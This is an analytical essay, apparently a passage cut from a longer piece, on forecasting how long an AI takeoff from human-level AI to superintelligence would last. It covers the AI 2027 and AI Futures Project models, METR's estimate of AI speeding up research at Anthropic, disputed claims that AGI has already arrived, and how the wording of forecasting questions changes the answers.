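| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
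| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, on the same terms | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 times | | |

AI 2027 gets the figures in the last column by estimating how long people would need without AI's help or more computing power, then allowing for the speed-up from AI. It estimates that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. That work would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. In the simulations, the speed-up climbs from 25 to 250 during this stage, and the median time is just under four months.

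The inputs are mostly guesswork, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. They estimated the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways and got factors of 417, 26 and 24. They settled on 25, partly because the first figure felt too high. One input was a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected slower progress, with median estimates of 0.55 years for the first stage and one year for the second.

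All of these durations assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and assuming such an early date shortens the forecast takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most obstacles that could delay a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have delayed the coder, so if the coder exists that early, those obstacles are probably absent.

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 as the group's central estimate.

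### One history, several lengths

Someone who accepts every date in the forecast can still choose where takeoff begins. These are the resulting lengths, first with the simulation's median dates and then with the dates in the story:

| Takeoff starts with | Median date | Months to superintelligence (April 2028) | Date in the story | Months to superintelligence (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
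| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 13 | March 2027 | 9 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 9 | August 2027 | 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 5 | November 2027 | 1 |

Forecasters disagree about which row to start from. In its note on a simpler timelines model, METR starts "takeoff" at the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, one milestone later than the AI Futures Project does. By METR's definition, the takeoff in the story lasts four months instead of nine.

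The 13 months in the first row is longer than the sum of the three stages' medians, which is about nine months. Long tails cause the difference, as they do with the two Metaculus medians. The 80% interval for the second stage, for example, runs from about two weeks to 56 years.

As in the older polls, subtracting median dates is an unreliable way to estimate the time between milestones. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says his median dates for two milestones in a newer forecast are three years apart, while his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years.

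### The model of December 2025

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 starts from a different milestone, the automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The superhuman coder had to do much more, matching a workforce in which everyone is as good as the best coder, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies.

Because the automated coder is a weaker system, it arrives earlier, and a takeoff counted from it lasts longer. Lifland told AXRP that his median from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a 20% chance of more than about ten years. Part of the increase from the one-year figure of April 2025 comes from the earlier start, so the two figures don't show that he now expects takeoff to be half as fast.

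The group became less confident of a fast takeoff, though. If takeoff starts with a superhuman coder in both models, the newer one gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as short as the older one's median. The main reason is a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before in the old model, but would take 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case if better taste were the only source of progress.

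If the first doubling takes six months, that small change in the ratio increases the time for ten doublings from about 19 months to 13 years. The actual forecasts differ much less because the new model also includes growth in computing power and further gains from automated coding. Growing computing power also makes it less likely that takeoff stalls for decades.

The new model also put the superhuman coder about three to five years later than the old one did, mostly because the group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then.

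### The criticism and the reply

Critics have focused on the start date. Titotal published a long critique of the model used to estimate it. Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's technical objections were right and that the group had changed the model in response, but he rejected the broader argument as too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

The group has corrected an error about diminishing returns in its old timelines model, in which AI that doubled the speed of software research would double the pace of progress indefinitely. In practice, the easy improvements run out. Lifland argues that the takeoff forecast did not have this problem, because it already estimates how long people would need to do the research left at each stage.

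METR objects instead to the newer model, in which changing one parameter can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter is for how much easier it gets to extend the length of task that AI can complete. METR suspects that nobody can estimate it well, because task length is itself poorly defined, and prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Kokotajlo had said much the same when the model came out, that he would rather extrapolate the speed-up in coding if the data existed. AXRP's host suggested that someone with other intuitions could just as legitimately get 2045 as 2027. Lifland called this unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate.

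He is probably right that no better trend was available, but the objection also affects the takeoff forecast. The April 2025 durations depended on a start in March 2027. If a reasonable change to one parameter moves the start by two decades, those durations apply to only a small share of the futures the model allows.

### The forecasts of 2026

The start date moved repeatedly during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they thought the pace was closer to 75%.

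In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also defined the milestone more plainly as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Using METR's estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress there 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts from the summer had given that less than a 4% chance. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the study, even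 Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

By their figures, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story, although a few months earlier they had judged progress to be behind it. The two comparisons measure different things, and the earlier one relied heavily on public data such as benchmark scores. But the expected start of takeoff moved by a year or more only after information came from inside one company.

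### Three dates for one event

A starting milestone that happens inside a company has at least three dates: when the system first works, when the company realises that it works, and when the public finds out.

Suppose that an automated coder first works on 1 January 2028. The company needs three months of trials to be sure, and announces the result on 1 October. Superintelligence arrives on 1 January 2029, and the company announces it the same day. The takeoff lasts 12 months, but the company measures nine because it counts from the end of the trials, and the public measures three because it counts from the first announcement.

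The error can also run the other way:

| | Start announced | Superintelligence announced | Length the public measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the start is secret | October 2028 | January 2029 | 3 months |
| Only the end is secret | January 2028 | October 2029 | 21 months |
| Both are secret for nine months | October 2028 | October 2029 | 12 months |

In all three rows the true dates are January 2028 and January 2029. The last row gives the right takeoff length, but the public learns of each event nine months late, so it hears that takeoff has begun only three months before superintelligence arrives. A forecaster who correctly believes that takeoffs last a year but starts counting at the announcement will expect superintelligence in October 2029, nine months after it has arrived.

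Secrecy matters more when takeoff is fast. If the starting event stays secret for nine months, a nine-month takeoff would appear to take no time, while a ten-year takeoff would appear to take nine years and three months, a difference few people would notice.

A company has good reasons to hide the start. An automated coder is valuable because rivals don't have one, and an announcement would attract imitators, spies and regulators. The company would have some of the same reasons to hide superintelligence, but the effects might be harder to conceal. Announcements, like poll verdicts, will therefore probably make takeoff look too short more often than too long.

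In the story, OpenBrain's internal AI is often at least a few months ahead of what outsiders can see. The government knows more than the public, China steals the model, and an employee eventually leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race between companies would probably shrink the gap between internal AI and what outsiders can see. When the December 2025 model came out, Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in the story.

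Even a company that wanted to be open would find it hard to show that it had a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland's full definition requires the company to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Outsiders with full access to the model would still need to know the company's computing budget, how many researchers it has and how fast its best coder works.

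### "Exists", "feasible", "announced" and "available"

Question writers choose among these dates, often without meaning to, when they choose a verb. Keep the same example, and add that the company could have built the automated coder in July 2027 if it had tried, and that it puts the system on sale in December 2028:

| The clock starts when the AI is | Date | Months until superintelligence exists |
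|---|---|---|
| Feasible | July 2027 | 18 |
| In existence | January 2028 | 12 |
| Publicly announced | October 2028 | 3 |
| Commercially available | December 2028 | 1 |

AI Impacts told its respondents to think about feasibility. That makes sense in a survey nobody will score, but no one can observe the day a machine becomes possible to build.

Measuring from when the system "exists" gives the length that most people probably mean by takeoff, though a forecasting website can't settle the question until someone reveals that date, perhaps years later. The company's records should show when it trained and first used the system, but the company might refuse to release them.

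"Publicly announced" is much easier to settle, and Metaculus' weak AGI question uses a version of it, but forecasters then have to predict a company's publicity as well as its technology. If one forecaster expects a 12-month takeoff whose first nine months are secret, and another expects a three-month takeoff with no secrecy, both should answer three months, even though they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

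Under the LEAP panel's definition, AGI must be "commercially available". Commercial release is the latest of the starting events and might never happen, because a company whose AI can do research may earn more by using it than by selling it, or may judge it too dangerous to sell.

The end milestone needs the same care. A question that starts the takeoff when human-level AI "exists" and ends it when superintelligence is "commercially available" would count the takeoff as unfinished for as long as the superintelligence's owner didn't sell it. Using "publicly announced" for both events is better, but it gives the right length only if the delay between first working and being announced is the same for both systems. A question writer could instead ask how much time will pass between the dates when the two systems first work, as established by evidence published later, and ask separately how long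 the first system will stay secret.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software against its hacking abilities. In June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. If a forecasting question measured time from when the model was "publicly announced", the clock would have started in April. If it used general availability, the clock would have started about two months later. If it used "exists", the clock would have started when the model first worked inside Anthropic, before the April announcement.

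Outsiders learned more from the study that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and saw performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the models. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the November forecasts depend on an uncertain estimate.

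Readers can't check that number. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the people who saw all of it were unsure how to interpret it. The company may therefore come to suspect only gradually that it has reached a starting milestone, and be unable to date it to a single day.

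Something like this may already have happened with a lesser milestone. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If a takeoff question had been timed from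 the date Anthropic reported a doubling, the choice between "just below two" and "not yet two" would have mattered a great deal.

A rule that requires companies to report on models in internal use could reveal a starting event that happens months before any release, which a rule that requires reports only at release would not. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR partly works this way. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Under those terms, the public would probably hear that a milestone had been reached without seeing most of the evidence.

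Outsiders might not learn of the starting event quickly, however. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it was judging. In the April 2025 forecast, a superhuman coder becomes a superhuman AI researcher in about four months.

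## Claims that AGI is already here and what they do to the forecasts

A company may hide an automated coder from outsiders, but even AGI that arrived publicly could have no agreed arrival date, because people who use the same public models disagree about whether those models qualify. In 2026 several researchers and company leaders claimed that AGI had arrived, and such claims imply dates ranging from the first large language models to September 2026. If any of these claims is right, the takeoff period has already started, and people who forecast its length when AGI still seemed to be in the future have to account for the time that has already passed.

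### The case that AGI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues make the fullest argument that AGI is already here. They use a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think critics hold machines to a standard that no person meets. Nobody has mastered every field, people confidently misremember things, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. We judge one another's intelligence by what we say and do. They conclude that, on the same kind of evidence, current language models have general intelligence if individual humans do.

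Erika Johnson, who wrote about the argument for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans manage. Chen and his co-authors argue that the best language models have reached the first two.

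They don't say when AGI arrived. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, so that is a natural early date for the first tier. Language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which would be a better date for anyone who also requires the second tier.

Other people put AGI earlier. Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, calls GPT-4 (released in March 2023) "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it almost always does short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts it earlier still. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes him as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language". He considers generality separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator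 is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

Company leaders have made more recent and less precise claims. On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term.

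Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was a little more specific. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), she suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, and noted that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

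### The case that it has not

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they divide cognition into ten abilities, following a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

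GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for working memory. Like GPT-4, it scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A new employee who remembered nothing from one day to the next would struggle in most jobs, even if they were very good at mathematics.

These scores date from October 2025, eleven months before Astra. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the line can't show when an ability that has stayed at zero will start to improve.

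Philosophers and scientists have raised a different kind of objection to the *Nature* article. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replies that people and language models can't be compared as black boxes. Intelligence is the only explanation anyone has for clever human behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this mechanism explains their output without any appeal to intelligence. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin writes that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

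These are serious objections to the claim that AI thinks, but they have little bearing on when to start timing a takeoff, because an AI that designs better chips speeds up technology whether or not it understands what a chip is.

Two other commenters at Daily Nous raise problems that do affect the timing. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of human-centred bias for mentioning tasks that need a body. Anyone who counts such tasks will date the arrival of AGI later. Will Conner argues that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals and pursuing them. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. They may be right, but people would have to plan and run every experiment for such a machine, so takeoff should take longer if it starts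 with an oracle than if it starts with an AI that can do research alone.

Two AGI pioneers who spoke to Musser also think that current models fall short. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than people read, instead of needing the whole internet. Ben Goertzel found that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

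Leaders within both OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about when AGI arrives, with one at each company placing it roughly in the present and another placing something like it in the future. Glenn Lockwood, who collects such statements, records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025. In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, while its chief research officer said the company was 80% of the way there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that he expected "powerful AI", able to do most or all jobs, in much less than five years.

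*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), treats this disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived, since a real arrival would end the argument. That seems too quick, because people can keep arguing about a vague word however capable the machines become.

| Who | What counts as AGI | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability gained through language | The first large language models |
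| Matuschak | A well-educated teenager's level on short intellectual tasks | March 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual human's | March to July 2025 |
| Brockman | No definition given | About September 2026 |
| Altman | No definition given | An internal system by the end of 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level on ten abilities | Around 2029, if scores rise in a straight line |

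### Uneven abilities and the moment of arrival

People who agree on a list of abilities could still disagree about when human-level AI arrived, because AI reaches human level in different abilities at different times. Suppose that ten abilities matter, that AI reaches human level in one of them each year from 2023 to 2032, and that each ability takes another three years to go far beyond human level. The takeoff is complete in 2035, when the last ability gets there. It lasts 12 years if the clock starts at the first ability, seven if it starts in 2028, when AI has reached human level in a majority, and three if it starts when AI has reached human level in all ten. AI is also far beyond people at the first ability in 2026, six years before it matches them at the last.

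In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had expected AI to master every human task slightly before it solved one of these problems. Alpöge and Claude solved this one about three years after the survey, while people still do many jobs better than AI.

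The date of AGI's arrival also depends on how reliable a system has to be. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. If the definition of AGI included working a full day without help, GPT-6 would qualify at the 50% rate but fall hours short at 80%. The same article describes a shop in San Francisco run by an AI that fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved leave and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

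The date someone gives for AGI also depends on which systems they count. A few days after Brockman's announcement, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that an internal model stronger than Astra found the solution, and that Astra helped formalise and check it. Someone who credits "AI" with every such result is describing a combination of systems that nobody can use, and will date AGI earlier than someone who requires one system to do everything.

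*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in separate fields, a system made of millions of specialised modules should count as AGI too. On that view, AGI could arrive gradually as modules are added, and a question asking for the month of its arrival would have no exact answer.

### What an earlier start does to the forecast

In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected about 30 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, with quartiles of about 8 and 120 months. They assumed that weak AGI had not yet arrived. If it had, and superintelligence still hasn't come by December 2026, then takeoffs shorter than the time already elapsed are impossible and the median has to rise.

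To see by how much, it helps to fit a curve. The median is nearly four times the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is four times the median, so the three points are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A log-normal curve therefore fits them well. Its median is 30 months. On a standard bell curve the quartiles lie 0.674 on either side of the middle, which gives the spread:

σ = ln(120 / 8) / (2 × 0.674) = 2.0

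Now suppose that the clock started in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 did so well in the Turing test. That was 21 months ago. The position of 21 months on the bell curve is

(ln 21 − ln 30) / 2.0 = −0.18

and 43% of the curve lies below that point. Those takeoffs would already be over, so 57% of the original probability remains. The new median splits this remainder in half, with 28.5% above it. On a bell curve, 28.5% lies above 0.567, which converts back into months as

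30 × e^(2.0 × 0.567) = 93

The median takeoff has risen from 30 months to 93. If we count from GPT-4's release in March 2023, 45 months ago, the same steps rule out 58% of the curve. Half of the remaining 42% is 21%. The point with 21% of the curve above it is 0.807 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the median about 150 months.

| Clock started | Months elapsed by December 2026 | Probability ruled out | Median takeoff (months) | Median wait from now (months) |
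|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0 | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| September 2026 (Astra) | 3 | 12% | 41 | 38 |
| March 2025 (GPT-4.5) | 21 | 43% | 93 | 72 |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 45 | 58% | 150 | 105 |

Perhaps surprisingly, the last column implies that a person who thinks AGI arrived long ago should expect to wait longer for superintelligence than a person who thinks it arrived today. On this curve, the median date is mid-2029 if AGI arrived today and autumn 2035 if it arrived with GPT-4.

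This happens because the forecasters gave substantial probability both to takeoffs of a few months and to takeoffs of a decade or more, and each month without superintelligence makes the slow kind more likely. If they had thought superintelligence had the same chance of arriving every month, the median wait from now would stay at 30 months regardless of the time elapsed, and the total would be 51 months for the GPT-4.5 start and 75 for the GPT-4 start. But a constant monthly chance with a median of 30 months would put the quartiles at about 12 and 60 months, a much narrower range than the forecasters gave.

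The 93-month figure changes little with the choice of curve, but the 150-month figure changes more. Forecasters gave a 12.1% chance of a takeoff longer than 600 months, while the log-normal curve gives only 7%. Interpolating between all the published points, including the 12.1%, gives about 96 months for the later start and about 180 for the earlier one.

The larger weakness is applying the forecast to these start dates at all. Metaculus forecasters had in mind a system that could pass four particular tests, and they expected that system in 2027. Someone who counts GPT-4 as AGI is starting from a much weaker system and should have forecast a longer interval to begin with.

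The calculation also assumes that the only news since the start is that superintelligence hasn't arrived. But in the past 21 months AI has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR has estimated that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. A forecaster should count developments like these, which could easily outweigh the effect of the elapsed time. So 93 and 150 months aren't good forecasts of takeoff, but they do show that a disagreement over a definition can triple the answer, or more, even among people who agree about how fast AI is improving.

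### The two-year window

If human-level AI arrived with GPT-4, the two-year window in the questions from Müller and Bostrom and from AI Impacts closed in March 2025 without superintelligence. If it arrived in March 2025, the window closes in March 2027, and if it arrived with Astra's release, the window closes in September 2028.

A missed window matters most to people who expected a fast takeoff. Take a respondent who agrees with the 2023 survey medians, 10% within two years and 60% within 30. Once two years have passed without superintelligence, her probability for the full 30 years becomes

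(60 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 56%

which is hardly a change. The Metaculus forecasters' figures were about 46% and 84%, and the same calculation takes their 84% down to 70%.

Few of the survey respondents would accept these starting dates, though. AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and none of the claims above goes that far. Müller and Bostrom's definition, under which a machine does most professions as well as a typical human, is closer to those claims. But Chen and colleagues base their claim on conversation, exams and research problems, and a system can be very good at all of those and still be unable to do most jobs.

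### If the end is disputed too

All of this assumes that superintelligence has not arrived. Someone could object that the end milestone is as vague as the start and may also have passed already. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could reasonably belong to the third tier Johnson describes, the revolutionary breakthroughs that Chen and colleagues call superhuman. If that tier marks superintelligence, a takeoff that began with GPT-4.5 in March 2025 ended in November 2026, after 20 months.

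Most definitions of superintelligence are far more demanding. Metaculus requires it to match the best humans at every task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. A superb result in one field meets neither definition. AI that is still worse than people at some jobs also hasn't exceeded the best humans in nearly all fields, so it is fair to treat superintelligence as still ahead.

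The objection is stronger as a warning about the future. Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Matuschak thinks one of Metaculus's descriptions of AGI sounds more like a weak superintelligence. If some people use "AGI" for what others call superintelligence, a survey that asks about the time between the two without defining either could get an answer of zero from someone who expects AI to improve slowly for decades.

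Uneven abilities will make the end of the takeoff hard to date for the same reasons as the start. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the arrival of AGI may be better pictured as a series of transformations across many areas of science and technology than as a single great change. In that case the takeoff could last for different lengths of time in mathematics, medicine and plumbing.

### Remedies for a start that may be past

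A question writer who suspects that AGI has already arrived could void the question, as Metaculus does when one of a question's assumptions fails. This spares forecasters an arbitrary score, but it discards their work and can distort their answers beforehand. The question will be scored only if AGI arrives so clearly that nobody disputes the date, which is more likely in an abrupt takeoff. Forecasters who realise this have a reason to answer only for the futures in which the question is scored, and doing so makes them predict too fast a takeoff.

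A second remedy is to date the start retroactively. In remarks quoted by Live Science, Brockman predicted that in a couple of years people will look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time". A panel could formally decide the date after the takeoff is over, when it would have all the evidence.

Until the panel decides, however, forecasters don't know how much of the interval has already passed. A forecaster might be sure that superintelligence will arrive in June 2031, but think the panel equally likely to choose March 2023, March 2025 or September 2026 as the start. She would have to spread her answer over 99, 75 and 57 months, and would look uncertain about AI when she was only uncertain about the panel. The panelists might also choose a start that fits a neat account of events, since they would already know the outcome.

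The question writer could instead ask about takeoff under several definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much these can differ. It checks the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns. Under economic definitions, the claim was undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers.

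Separate questions would let people who disagree about what "AGI" means compare their forecasts. They would also expose careless answers, because a forecaster who expects superintelligence in June 2031 should give a different interval for each starting date. Someone who writes "30 months" every time is probably reacting to the term "AGI" without thinking about dates. The drawback is a longer questionnaire, or fewer answers to each version. Verdicts on whether AGI has arrived also go out of date. Aguilera Briones relied on a 2025 result of 24% on puzzles that test learning. With the right software around it, Astra has since come close to a perfect score on a newer set, although ARC Prize cautions that such a score doesn't prove AGI.

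A question that names a specific system avoids most of these problems. For example, "How many months after the release of GPT-6 Astra will superintelligence arrive?" counts from 3 September 2026, a date anyone can look up. Respondents don't have to assume that AGI has arrived or decide what it is, and later judgments about when it arrived can't change the start date.

But a question like that is about how long after Astra's release superintelligence will arrive. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI is still ten years away will include those ten years, so her answer no longer measures takeoff as she understands it. The researcher would have to ask her separately when human-level AI arrived or will arrive, under a stated definition, and how long she expects takeoff to last from then. The forecaster should give that length directly, because subtracting one median date from another can mislead,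 as Lifland's forecasts showed.
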